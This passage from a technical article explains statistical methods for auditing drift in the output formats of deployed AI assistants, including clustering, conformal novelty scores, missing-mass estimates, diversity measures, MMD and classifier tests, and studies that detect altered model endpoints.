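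The same problem occurred with customer messages to a bank. In *Agentic Clustering* (2026), a system of AI agents had created types for resetting a forgotten PIN, unblocking a PIN and setting up a new one, but none for simply changing a PIN. Messages about changing a PIN went into the nearest type with low confidence scores, which helped to reveal the gap. A search then found 40 such messages, and the system added a type for them.

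A format monitor can have an "unassigned" category for outputs that don't fit any existing type. The auditor sets a maximum distance from each type's centre, perhaps the distance that includes 99 per cent of its reference outputs, and leaves anything further away unassigned. The reference outputs used to set this limit should be different from those used to fit the centres. Otherwise the limit would be too tight, and too many later outputs would be left unassigned.

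Some clustering pipelines remove the unassigned category. *Unsupervised Document and Template Clustering using Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) runs HDBSCAN on documents, then gives each unassigned document the type of its nearest neighbours. That makes sense for filing documents, but in a monitor it would hide the outputs that most need attention.

### Refitting the types

The other design is to cluster each period's outputs separately. A new format can then get its own type if it is common enough, but the auditor has to match the new types to the old ones.

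Huang, Gioacchini and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Cluster Analysis to Detect and Track Novelty in Network Telescopes*, did this with computers that sent unsolicited traffic to a block of unused internet addresses. They ran HDBSCAN every day for 20 days on about 8,000 computers and found 53 to 69 groups each day. To match groups between days, they calculated what share of an old group's still-active members were in each new group. They counted a group as surviving if one new group contained at least 65 per cent of these members, and as split if no new group contained that many but at least one contained 30 per cent. Most groups survived each day, and only 2 to 3 per cent split.

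This worked because many of the same computers appeared again the next day. An assistant's October outputs are all new, but the auditor can apply October's types to the stored September outputs, so that every September output has both an old and a new label.

Without this step, matching can show drift that didn't happen. Suppose 30 per cent of September's answers belong to the "cards" type. The assistant doesn't change, but when the auditor refits the types in October, the algorithm splits cards into those with pictures (18 per cent) and those without (12 per cent). A naive method that matches each old type to the new type with the nearest centre pairs "cards" with "cards with pictures". The auditor then records a 12-point fall in cards and a new format that makes up 12 per cent of answers. The total variation distance is 0.12 when it should be zero.

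Labelling the September outputs with October's types reveals the error. The table also shows what a real change would look like if the assistant started to leave out the pictures.

| | September outputs | October outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **No change:** cards with pictures | 18% | 18% |
| **No change:** cards without pictures | 12% | 12% |
| **Real change:** cards with pictures | 30% | 18% |
| **Real change:** cards without pictures | 0% | 12% |

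The naive method gives the same report in both cases.

Matching rules based on overlap help, but they have their own thresholds. The old type has 60 per cent of its members in one new type and 40 per cent in the other, so it counts as split under the rules that Huang and colleagues used. If the shares had been 21 and 9 per cent instead, 70 per cent of the members would have stayed together. Under the same rules, the card type would then have counted as surviving and the others as a new type, and the auditor would have reported a false 9-point fall. *A time resolved clustering method revealing longterm structures* (2019) notes that a cluster that splits may keep its identity or disappear, depending on the rules.

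Some systems start each refit from the previous result, which makes the types steadier but harder to check. Polis, a platform for online discussion, groups participants by how they vote on statements, and each update begins where the last one ended. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, could not reproduce the reported groups from the exported data, which contain only the final state. Bugs in the code may have contributed to the failure. An auditor who refits this way should store every intermediate result.

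Clustering both months' outputs together avoids the need to match types between months, since each type then has a September share and an October share. But the types change whenever a new month is added, and so do the figures for earlier months.

Frozen types seem better for regular monitoring, with an occasional refit to look for formats they miss. When a refit finds a useful new type, the auditor can publish a new version of the list and recount the old outputs with it. *Taxi* (2026), a system for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, similarly publishes each taxonomy as a numbered version and reassigns all the steps in the project when a new version comes out.

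### Checking the types

A bootstrap shows how much the types depend on the particular sample. From a reference sample of 1,000 outputs, the auditor draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They fit the types to this new sample, use them to label the original outputs, and compare the new labels with the original ones. They repeat this perhaps 100 times.

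The adjusted Rand index is a common way to compare two sets of labels. It starts from the share of pairs of outputs on which the two sets agree, either because both put the pair in the same type or because both separate it. It then corrects for chance:

adjusted index = (agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose that the other answers in the split-card example are 45 per cent paragraphs and 25 per cent tables, and that these types don't change. Among 1,000 outputs, the old and new labels disagree only on the 180 × 120 = 21,600 pairs made up of one card answer with pictures and one without. They agree on 95.7 per cent of the 499,500 pairs, and the adjusted index is 0.90. Agreement is this high even though the refit led to the false 12-point fall, so the auditor should also record how much each type's share varies across the bootstrap samples.

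A clustering can be stable even when K is wrong. In *Clustering stability*, von Luxburg (2010) gives the example of three groups, two of which lie close together. With K = 2, k-means merges the same two every time, so the result is stable but wrong. If K is larger than the number of real groups, the algorithm has to split one, and which group it splits may depend on the sample. That could easily cause the split-card error. Instability also tends to rise with K even when the data contain no groups, so the score needs a baseline. One option is to shuffle each column of the data separately, which destroys any groups, and repeat the test.

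The number of types can vary greatly with the grouping method. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that language models' metaphors about time form just two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They collected 750 metaphors on each of 12 topics from 15 models, and also obtained 2,150 responses about time from the researchers who made the original claim.

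| Method | Clusters per topic, new responses | Clusters, original authors' responses |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture model, 128 dimensions | 22–41 | 42 |
| Mixture model, 256 dimensions | 20–52 | 44 |
| HDBSCAN | 6–17 | 5 |
| Spectral method | 4–23 | 4 |

The question of how many clusters exist has no sensible answer here. But none of the methods found only two at these settings, so the evidence against the original claim does not depend on the choice of method. As a check without embeddings, a language model labelled what each of the 750 new metaphors about time compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent, with many rarer comparisons. A format auditor can similarly calculate drift with 5, 10, 20 and 40 types and report the whole range.

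People also need to look at the outputs, because the numbers can't show what the outputs in a type have in common. *Taxi* recommends reading examples from the centre of each group, its edge and a varied selection, since a group that looks coherent at the centre may be a mixture further out. For formats, they should also check the topics, because a "cards" type containing only laptop answers would suggest content leakage.

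Every report should include the unassigned share. If it rises from 3 to 12 per cent, the shares of the named types will probably fall, even if the assistant still uses their formats in the same proportions to each other. A high unassigned share at the start may mean that the types describe the formats poorly. *One Tool, One Taste?* counts each unassigned homepage as a separate design when it estimates the number of distinct designs, which keeps unusual pages in the results.

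### Are the types real?

A sceptic could argue that the types are artefacts of the algorithm because formats vary continuously. An answer can have one bullet point or twenty, and the first of three cards can be slightly or much wider than the others. K-means returns K types whether or not the outputs fall into separate groups.

Von Wegner and Hermann (2026) tested this kind of objection in *Clustering without clusters*, using recordings of the brain's electrical activity, which researchers routinely sort into a handful of "microstates". They simulated four systems whose data form a single connected shape. By a standard criterion, the best K was still about four to eight. The cluster centres were also consistent across 50 simulations of each system, which many would take as evidence that the clusters were real. HDBSCAN found only one cluster in each system and in the brain recordings.

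It isn't surprising that the centres were reproducible. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, k-means with K = 2 will always put its centres near 25 and 75, because those positions minimise the squared distance. A bootstrap would therefore give the types a good score even if the data had no distinct groups, so it can't show that the types are real. HDBSCAN is more informative, but common versions of the software never put all the data in a single group unless the user changes a setting.

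A drift monitor doesn't need natural types. In *What are the true clusters?*, Hennig (2015) distinguishes realist aims, where researchers want to discover structure that exists in the world, from constructive aims, where they divide up data for a practical purpose. Age bands serve a constructive aim. A cutoff at 65 is arbitrary, but a rise in the share of people over 65 is still a fact about the population. Likewise, if the format types stay fixed, a change in their shares is real if it is larger than chance would explain, even if the boundaries are arbitrary. Von Wegner and Hermann similarly say that microstates could remain a valid way to divide up a continuous process.

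This reply supports the claim that the formats have changed, but the change in each type's share can still mislead readers about how much they changed. Suppose the first card's share of the card area is spread evenly between 35 and 45 per cent, and the boundary between "equal cards" and "featured card" is at 40 per cent. If every first card grows by 2 percentage points, the "featured card" type rises from 50 to 70 per cent of these answers. With the boundary at 50 per cent, the same growth would not change the shares. A headline of "featured cards up 20 points" would be accurate with the boundary at 40 per cent, but most readers would imagine a much bigger redesign.

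The conclusion should therefore hold when the bins change. *One Tool, One Taste?* tried 60 combinations of settings for its 73 homepages, because clustering so few points is sensitive to settings, and cross-checked its count of distinct designs with a measure that uses no clusters. A format auditor can vary K, the starting points and the boundaries in the same way. A decline in cards that appears under nearly all settings is a fairly solid finding. If the direction depends on the settings, the auditor should drop the types for that question and report the underlying feature, such as the average width of the first card.

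## Detecting new formats and the loss of old ones

When format types are frozen, new formats can show up only in the "unassigned" category, and the types' boundaries determine which outputs belong there. A novelty score instead measures how far each new output is from the stored outputs, without using types.

### Distance to the nearest precedents

The usual novelty score is the distance from a new output to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference sample, computed from either descriptors or embeddings. In an invented example, an October answer contains a savings calculator, and its three nearest September outputs are at distances of 0.08, 0.41 and 0.44. With k = 1 the score is 0.08, and the calculator looks ordinary because the assistant produced a similar one in September. With k = 3 the score is 0.44. The choice of k determines how many similar reference outputs a format must have before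 it stops counting as new.

*GUIDE* (2026), a system for generating screens that fit an existing design, makes much the same comparison for the opposite purpose. Its encoder turns a screenshot into a vector that represents visual style, and a candidate screen scores well if its vector is close to those of a set of reference screens.

A single distance cut-off would treat formats unequally. Infographics usually differ from each other more than tables do, so an ordinary infographic could score higher than a new kind of table. Comparing each score with those of answers to similar requests helps correct for this.

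### Turning distances into p-values

To know whether 0.44 is large, the auditor needs the scores of ordinary outputs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a method that works with any outlier score. The auditor splits the reference sample in two, looks for neighbours in one part, and scores the n outputs in the other part against it. The split matters because an output's distance to a sample that contains it is zero. The p-value of a new output x is then

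p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as large as s(x)) / (n + 1),

where s(x) is its score. (Bates and colleagues give low scores to outliers, so their inequality points the other way.) If 19 of 999 held-out outputs score at least 0.44, the calculator's p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02. An unchanged assistant would produce a p-value that low about 2 per cent of the time. The p-value can't go below 1/(n + 1), so with only 99 held-out outputs even a completely unprecedented page gets 0.01.

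The auditor can define the novelty rate as the share of new outputs with a p-value of 0.05 or less. Without drift it should be 5 per cent, but Bates and colleagues stress that this holds only on average over many possible held-out samples, and an auditor has just one. With 99 held-out outputs, the actual false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 2 to 10 per cent, but with 999 it will usually be between 4 and 6 per cent. Chance in the new sample widens that last range, so an unchanged assistant would normally have a novelty rate of 3 to 7 per cent in 1,000 new outputs.

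The auditor can choose which outputs to inspect with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false entries in a list. For a limit of 10 per cent among m outputs, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank r at which the p-value is no more than 0.10 × r/m, and lists the first r outputs. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds for conformal p-values even though they all depend on the same held-out outputs. The same dependence makes Fisher's method for combining p-values unreliable, with a false-alarm rate of 20.5 per cent instead of 5 when there are three times as many new outputs as held-out ones.

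The procedure can miss a rare new format. With 999 held-out outputs and 1,000 new ones, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so the list is either empty or has at least ten entries. A format that appeared only five times could be listed only if there were other outliers.

### What breaks the calibration

The p-value relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the held-out and new outputs would not change their joint probability. The outputs are exchangeable if they are drawn independently and neither the assistant nor the mix of requests has changed. The new output's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, apart from ties.

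The test can detect a change in the assistant because the change breaks exchangeability. But a change in the request mix, the browser or the encoder also breaks exchangeability, and the p-values look the same in each case. The auditor can also break exchangeability by accident, such as by removing faulty pages from the September sample but not from October's.

Reweighting can help if the mix of requests is the only thing that has changed and the auditor knows how it changed. *ConfHit* (2026), which uses conformal p-values in generative design, points to extensions of this kind. Suppose comparisons rise from 30 to 50 per cent of requests. Each held-out comparison then counts as 1.67 outputs (50/30), and every other held-out answer as 0.71 (50/70). Reweighting can't correct for a kind of request missing from September's sample, because the sample has no answers of that kind to reweight.

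### How much novelty to expect without drift

With conformal p-values, the auditor sets the expected novelty rate by choosing a cut-off. The auditor can instead call an output new only if its format never occurs in the reference sample. The expected rate then equals the missing mass, which is the total probability of all formats absent from the sample, so it depends on how many rare formats the assistant has.

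Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. The Good-Turing estimate is

missing mass ≈ number of formats seen exactly once / sample size.

When we remove one output from a sample of 1,000, its format is missing from the other 999 only if it was a singleton, a format seen exactly once. The share of outputs with singleton formats is therefore the share that would have been new to the rest of the sample. The next output is compared with 1,000 outputs instead of 999, so its chance of having a new format is about the same.

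With 80 singletons in 1,000 outputs, the estimate is 8 per cent, so about 80 of the next 1,000 outputs should have formats absent from the reference sample even if nothing has changed. If 40 other formats occurred exactly twice, the forecast error would have a standard deviation of about 15, so 150 such outputs would need an explanation. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a looser bound that holds for any distribution of formats. In a sample of 1,000, the missing mass has less than a 1 per cent chance of exceeding its expected value by 7 percentage points.

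The forecast of 80 is a number of outputs, several of which may share a format. The Good-Toulmin estimate, which *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) also covers, gives the number of distinct new formats expected in a second sample of the same size. It takes the number of formats seen once, subtracts the number seen twice, adds the number seen three times, and so on. If these numbers are 80, 40, 20, 10 and so on, halving each time, the estimate is about 53 new formats.

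All of these figures depend on what counts as the same format. If a finer definition also records column counts and card widths, the same 1,000 outputs might contain 700 singletons. The forecast would then be 700, and finding 700 new outputs in October would not indicate drift. If the definition is so fine that every output is a singleton, the forecast is 1,000 and the novelty rate can't rise.

Rusia and colleagues listed 63 reasonable designs for one screen, on which an administrator assigns roles to clinic staff. Some differed only in their state, such as a filtered table, an empty search or a confirmation that a change had been saved. Merging these left 51 structures. An auditor who takes screenshots at different moments without merging those that differ only in state would create singletons in the same way.

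The estimate is more reliable in absolute than in relative terms. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), the estimator is consistent only under assumptions about the distribution, and no estimator of the missing mass is consistent for every distribution. If a sample of 1,000 contains two singletons, it is safe to conclude that the missing mass is small, but it could still be several times the estimated 0.2 per cent.

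The forecast can be wrong for a prompt panel because the panel's outputs are not independent draws from a single distribution. Suppose the auditor sends each prompt twice in September, and each prompt has two equally likely layouts that no other prompt produces. The two runs will differ for half of the prompts, so half of the outputs are singletons and the forecast is that 50 per cent of October outputs will be new. But an October output is new only if both September runs produced the other layout, which happens 25 per cent of the time. A real rise from 25 to 45 per cent would then look like a fall, because 45 is below the forecast of 50. If the auditor compared each October output with only one September run of its prompt, the expected rate without drift would also be 50 per cent and would match the forecast.

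### New, rare, broken or off topic

A format that appears in a sample for the first time may be one the assistant was already using. A format that makes up 0.1 per cent of answers has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. The best evidence of a real change is a group of new outputs that resemble each other. If a format is equally common in both months, each appearance is equally likely to fall in either sample, so the chance that ten appearances all fall in October is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. An auditor who searched hundreds of rare formats to find this one should confirm the result on fresh outputs. Checking a larger archive of old outputs also helps, since it may show that the format was already in use.

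Broken pages are easier to identify. In a trial of webpage generation reported in *Mine, Sample, Render*, Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026) rejected any page with a broken image or fewer than 100 characters of visible text. They note that these checks show only that a page renders, not that it is usable. Rusia and colleagues sent errors back to the model, and all sixteen designs that failed at first worked after one repair. A monitor shouldn't repair pages this way, since users would have seen the broken version. It makes more sense to count broken pages separately, after reloading each one to rule out a fault in the auditor's browser.

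When a new format appears, it can be hard to tell whether the assistant has changed or people are asking about new topics. Suppose people start asking for wedding seating plans in October, and the assistant draws floor plans with movable chairs. It might have done the same in September if anyone had asked. To find out, the auditor would have to send the October requests to the September version, if the company still offers it. Otherwise, the auditor can check whether floor plans also appear in answers to the prompt panel, whose requests haven't changed.

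If a company changed the visual style in its system instructions, as Leviathan and colleagues did, a monitor with an image encoder could show the novelty rate jumping towards 100 per cent even though the model had not changed. Scoring the component trees as well would help, because changing only colours and fonts leaves the tree unchanged. A new format is not necessarily harmful, and any effect on people's choices needs separate evidence.

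### When formats disappear

Suppose an assistant's answers in September are 40 per cent paragraphs, 30 per cent lists and 30 per cent cards. In October, 90 per cent are cards. Every October answer closely resembles hundreds of earlier ones, so none gets a high novelty score, even though most of the variety has gone.

If the forecast was 80 new outputs and only 20 appear, the assistant may have stopped using many of its rare formats. To see which ones, the auditor can swap the samples and score each September output by its distance to the October outputs. A September layout with no close match in October has either vanished or become rare.

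Some formats will go missing by chance, so the auditor needs a baseline. In another experiment, Triaridis and colleagues generated weather reports for ten cities and measured coverage, the share of 2017's actual weather combinations that appeared in the reports. When GPT-5-mini chose the weather itself, coverage was 21 per cent. When the researchers supplied combinations drawn from real weather in 2016, coverage was 83 per cent, so even reports based on a year of real weather missed about a sixth of the next year's combinations.

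In the cards example, paragraphs and lists are still present, so the swap would not detect the narrowing either. That takes a measure of diversity, and the simplest is the mean pairwise distance:

D = average of d(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of different outputs,

where d is the distance between two outputs. If d is 0 for the same format and 1 for different formats, D is the chance that two outputs have different formats. It falls from 1 − (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.66 in September to 1 − (0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.19 in October.

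With graded distances, D can rise while formats disappear. If the first card's width is spread evenly over a range, two answers differ by a third of that range on average. If the assistant later uses only the narrowest and widest cards, half the time each, the average difference rises to half the range, even though the assistant no longer uses any width in between.

The Vendi score handles this case better. It starts from a table of similarities between outputs, with 1 for identical outputs and 0 for completely dissimilar ones. Dividing the table by the number of outputs gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ add up to 1, and the score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ). It can be read as the effective number of different outputs. Ten identical pages score 1, ten completely dissimilar pages score 10, and five copies each of two completely dissimilar pages score 2. In the cards example, the score falls from 3.0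 to 1.5. The score can't exceed the number of outputs, so both samples have to be the same size.

Both measures are reliable only if their distances reflect differences in format. Qiu and colleagues found that similarity between embeddings of whole text responses had a correlation of 0.14 with people's ratings of how similar the responses were in form, which was not statistically significant. A fall in the average distance between such embeddings would therefore be weak evidence of a change in format. A sample with more varied requests will also usually contain more varied answers. To remove this effect, the auditor can calculate diversity among repeated answers to each prompt and then average over the prompts.

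### Design Creativity Bench

Design Creativity Bench (Rusia et al., October 2026) used mean pairwise distance to compare 15 models. Its briefs covered 80 design tasks, each in two versions with the same goal and type of screen but a different product and content. For example, both versions might ask for an account settings page with a profile, password and preferences. The briefs gave no instructions on style or layout. Each model produced one design for each of the 160 briefs, for a total of 2,400 designs across all models.

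The distance compares two pages section by section, using learned embeddings. Larger sections count for more, sections below the first screenful count for less, and colour makes up a tenth of the score. In a check on 100 pairs of designs, a pair that reviewers called distinct had a larger distance than one they called a rehash 85 per cent of the time.

Originality is the average distance between a model's designs and those of other companies' models on the same brief. Creative range is the average distance between a model's two designs for a task. Human designers, included as a reference, worked from the same briefs and could adapt examples from public design libraries. Their originality is the average distance between their designs and the models' designs.

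| | Originality | Creative range | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.646 | 0.472 | 99.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.643 | 0.603 | 97.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.579 | 0.634 | 95.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.547 | 0.615 | 96.8% |
| All 15 models | 0.592 | 0.581 | 97.2% |
| Human reference | 0.764 | 0.902 | 98.0% |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest originality of the 15 models, nearly tied with Grok 4.7, and the narrowest creative range. Its designs differ from those of other models but resemble one another across products. The rankings for originality and creative range were essentially unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.13).

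Rusia and colleagues later added 18 models, and 12 of them scored higher on originality than GPT-6 Astra. The highest, Seed 1.6 Flash, scored 0.810, more than the human reference, but its designs met only 73.7 per cent of the briefs' criteria. None of the 12 met more than 91 per cent. A page can differ from the others because it is inventive or because it omits part of what the brief asked for, so a monitor should report diversity alongside the share of outputs that meet their briefs.

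The gap between the models and people is large but hard to interpret. Several designers contributed to the human reference, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much each one repeats their own work. Two different people may have designed the two versions of a task, which would make the human range wider than a single designer's. All the researchers work for Kombai, which sells AI design tools and so has an interest in the subject. A company may also want a narrow range, since users can navigate a consistent interface more easily.

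The benchmark compares models at one time, so it can't show drift. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.587 for originality and 0.505 for range, and the later GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.642 and 0.487, but these scores don't measure how either model's designs changed while people were using it. Originality also depends on the other models in the comparison, so an unchanged model's score would fall if other models' designs became more like its own. Rusia and colleagues address this by scoring each added model only against the stored designs of the original 15 models. An auditor could score one assistant against the same stored designs every month, and could measure its creative range without comparing it to other models.

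### "Mine, Sample, Render"

In their webpage trial, also from October 2026, Triaridis and colleagues measured how much a model's pages vary when it answers the same request repeatedly. They used 100 tasks, each with a document that supplied the text and any pictures. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 each made ten pages per task from the prompt alone, and ten more in each of two conditions with added design instructions.

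The added instructions came from collections of existing webpages. A language model compared the pages in small groups and listed the features they shared or differed in, such as a light background or a left-aligned column. This produced 485 features from WebSight, a collection of simple synthetic pages, and 5,484 from the more realistic pages in Design2Code. For each new page, a program sampled a combination of features based on how often they occurred together in the collection and added them to the model's instructions.

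The researchers calculated two Vendi scores, each with a maximum of 10, one from screenshots and the other from a description of each page's structure. The description recorded the layout, sizes, fonts and colours in broad categories and omitted the wording. The ten pages for a task also had the same source material, so differences in topic had little effect on either score.

| | Structure | Screenshots |
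|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, prompt only | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 with WebSight features | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.5 with Design2Code features | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Kimi K2.6, prompt only | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 with WebSight features | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 with Design2Code features | 3.3 | 3.2 |

With the prompt alone, ten pages from GPT-5.5 had about as much variety as two completely different ones. The added features raised this to about four without any change to the model, so the model could produce a wider range of pages than it did by default. Editing a deployed assistant's system instructions could presumably widen or narrow the range similarly.

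As a second measure, GPT-5-mini received a mix of ten pages made from the prompt alone and ten made with added features, and repeatedly removed the page least like the rest. For GPT-5.5's pages, at least 95 per cent of the first ten removed had the added features. For Kimi K2.6's pages with Design2Code features, 81 per cent did, even though the Vendi score for screenshots had barely changed. The two measures can therefore give conflicting results on whether variety has increased. This trial also compares conditions at a single time, so it gives no evidence of drift.

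### Evidence of growing sameness

Other research on generated web design also finds sameness, but mostly at a single point in time. In *Design Theater*, Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026) gave 24 tasks to five tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Vercel's v0. The resulting 120 interfaces were similar in appearance and layout but varied more in colour. The study included no comparison with human designers, so it is unclear whether five of them would have differed more.

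*Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses the risks of sameness but does not measure it. In one example, models generated a minimalist layout for a Japanese site and justified it as a cultural preference, although Japanese web pages tend to be dense. An average diversity score could miss the loss of dense pages if they were only a small part of the sample.

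Imteyaz and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Goree and others that measured a similar trend in websites. The study reported that websites grew more alike after 2007, with the distance between layouts falling by more than 30 per cent, largely because developers adopted shared libraries such as Bootstrap. An assistant that builds its pages from a single component library could come to use a narrower range of formats for a similar reason.

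The closest evidence for language models comes from Qiu and colleagues, who collected at least 30 answers to each of 279 prompts from every model in the five open-weight families they followed. Between the 2024 and 2026 releases, the average distance between a model's own answers changed significantly on 22 of 25 measures and fell on 17 of them. The distance between different models changed on 21 measures and rose on 14. The newer models repeated themselves more but resembled each other less, which is similar to GPT-6 Astra's combination of high originality and narrow range. Most of the measures concern wording rather than format. An auditor could look for the same pattern by repeatedly giving a deployed assistant the same panel of prompts.

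## Testing whether the distribution has moved

Type shares, novelty rates and diversity scores each miss some kinds of change. Two broader tests compare whole samples of outputs without sorting them into types. One compares how similar outputs are within and between periods, and the other trains a classifier to predict an output's date.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The first test needs a kernel, a function that scores how similar any two outputs are. If the assistant has not changed, a September output should be as similar, on average, to an October output as to another September output. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures departures from this:

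MMD² = mean similarity within September + mean similarity within October − 2 × mean similarity between the two months.

In an invented example, the kernel is 1 if two answers show the same number of options, 0.5 if the numbers differ by one, and 0 otherwise. Four September answers show 3, 3, 4 and 4 options, and four October answers show 5, 5, 6 and 6.

| | Pairs | Total similarity | Mean similarity |
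|---|---|---|---|
| Within September | 6 | 4 | 0.667 |
| Within October | 6 | 4 | 0.667 |
| Between the months | 16 | 2 | 0.125 |

MMD² is therefore 0.667 + 0.667 − 0.25, or about 1.08. The calculation excludes pairs that match an output with itself, so without drift the estimate averages zero and is sometimes slightly negative.

The kernel determines which changes the test can detect. With cosine similarity, MMD² is the squared distance between the two months' average vectors, after every vector is scaled to length 1, so it misses any change that leaves the average unchanged. A Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two vectors, can detect any change in the vectors' distribution, given enough outputs. Analysts often set σ to the median distance between outputs. In the earlier example where an assistant moved from three or five options to mostly four, the Fréchet distance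 was zero, but the simple kernel above gives 0.22. No kernel can correct for content leakage, because kernels compare outputs using everything in the embedding or descriptors, including any leaked content.

### The classifier test

For the second test, the auditor labels each output with its month, trains a classifier on half of the outputs, and uses it to predict the month of the rest. With equal numbers from each of the two months, random guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. If the classifier is right for 54 per cent of 1,000 test outputs, the result is significant, because chance alone would produce accuracy that high less than 1 per cent of the time.

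Accuracy also gives a rough minimum for the size of the change. The best possible classifier is right with probability 1/2 + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance, so an accuracy of 54 per cent suggests a distance of at least about 0.08. In the four-template example, where the distance was 0.10, the best possible classifier would be right only 55 per cent of the time.

The auditor can read the outputs that the classifier dates most confidently, which often shows what has changed. But the classifier will also use clues unrelated to format. October pages may mention newer phones or contain the word "October", so the classifier should receive descriptors or masked pages. It also makes sense to test it on prompts it did not see in training. Otherwise it may learn that the assistant now recommends a different laptop in answer to one prompt, which is not a change in format.

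An accuracy of 50 per cent doesn't prove that nothing changed, because the classifier may be too simple or have too few examples.

### Permutation p-values

The auditor can get a p-value for either test by shuffling the dates. If the assistant has not changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, and the real labelling should not stand out from random ones. The auditor calculates the statistic with the real dates, then reassigns the dates at random, perhaps 999 times, and recalculates it each time:

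p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large) / (1 + number of shuffles).

In the MMD example, there are 70 ways to split eight answers into two groups of four. Only the real split and its mirror image give a value as high as 1.08, so p is 2/70, or 0.029. For the classifier test, the auditor can shuffle only the dates of the test outputs, which avoids retraining the classifier for each shuffle.

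An auditor using a prompt panel has to shuffle dates within each prompt, because answers to different prompts are not interchangeable. Suppose the auditor sends each of 100 prompts ten times a month. In September, 50 of the prompts always produce a table and the others never do. In October, six of those 50 produce a table only half the time, so the share of answers with tables falls from 50 to 47 per cent.

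If the auditor shuffles all 2,000 answers together, the number of answers to table-producing prompts varies between the two groups. The difference in table share then has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and a 3-point fall has a p-value of about 0.18. Shuffling within each prompt removes this variation. The 94 unchanged prompts contribute no difference, and a random shuffle would reproduce the full 3-point fall less than once in a billion times, so the p-value is 0.001, the smallest possible with 999 shuffles.

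Shuffling all the answers together can also cause false alarms. If many of October's requests for comparisons fail, the October sample contains fewer tables, and the test would count the missing answers as drift. Shuffling within prompts avoids this because each month keeps the same number of answers to each prompt as in the real data.

Outputs from the same day may also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to drift. Kaplan's readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. To allow for this, the auditor can run the whole panel on several days in each month and shuffle whole days. Four days in each month again give 70 possible splits, so p can't go below 0.029, and a stricter test needs more days.

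### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) applied this approach to language-model services in *Model Equality Testing*. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, and some alter them to save money, for example by quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. Gao and colleagues wanted users to be able to detect such changes from the output text alone.

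Their kernel counts the positions at which two responses have the same character or token, and it compares only responses to the same prompt. The MMD is then averaged across prompts, so differences in subject between prompts don't affect the result. In the main experiments, models continued 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages for up to 50 tokens each. With an average of ten responses per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four while keeping false alarms near 5 per cent.

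Power varied widely around the median. The test detected 8-bit quantization 79 per cent of the time for Llama 3 8B but only 8 per cent of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, barely above the false-alarm rate. Replacing one model with another was much easier to detect. Even in a harder version of the test that compared characters, power was 100 per cent for most pairs of models and about 75 per cent for the closest ones.

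In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (points of access to a model) from nine providers and found that 11 served something different from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. For Llama 3 8B, the MMD between Perplexity's endpoint and Meta's weights was 0.03, about the same as between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. An MMD is much easier to interpret when it is compared with the MMD between two familiar models. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. Liang, Gao's co-author, co-founded that company. The paper discloses this and says the company did not see the research before publication.

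The study proposes using the same test to detect changes over time, but the audit compared endpoints with published weights, not with their own earlier outputs. The paper's permutation procedure shuffles all responses together, which is valid when prompts are drawn at random but can reduce statistical power when the panel of prompts is fixed. Anyone adapting the method to a fixed panel should therefore also change how responses are shuffled.

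The kernel would also need replacing, because one that compares layouts position by position can miss changes in which parts appear together. Suppose half of an assistant's answers are a heading followed by a table, and half are a paragraph followed by cards. If the assistant starts following headings with cards and paragraphs with tables, every answer has a new layout, but each part is as common in each position as before, so MMD² is zero.

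### Later tests of language-model services

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a much cheaper method. They send a model the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They repeat this several times on each date, average the values for each token, and use a permutation test to compare the averages across dates. On a benchmark of small changes to five open models, the method had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. AUC is the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146.

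Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, but they had no ground truth to check these against. They say they contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of these said it makes changes regularly.

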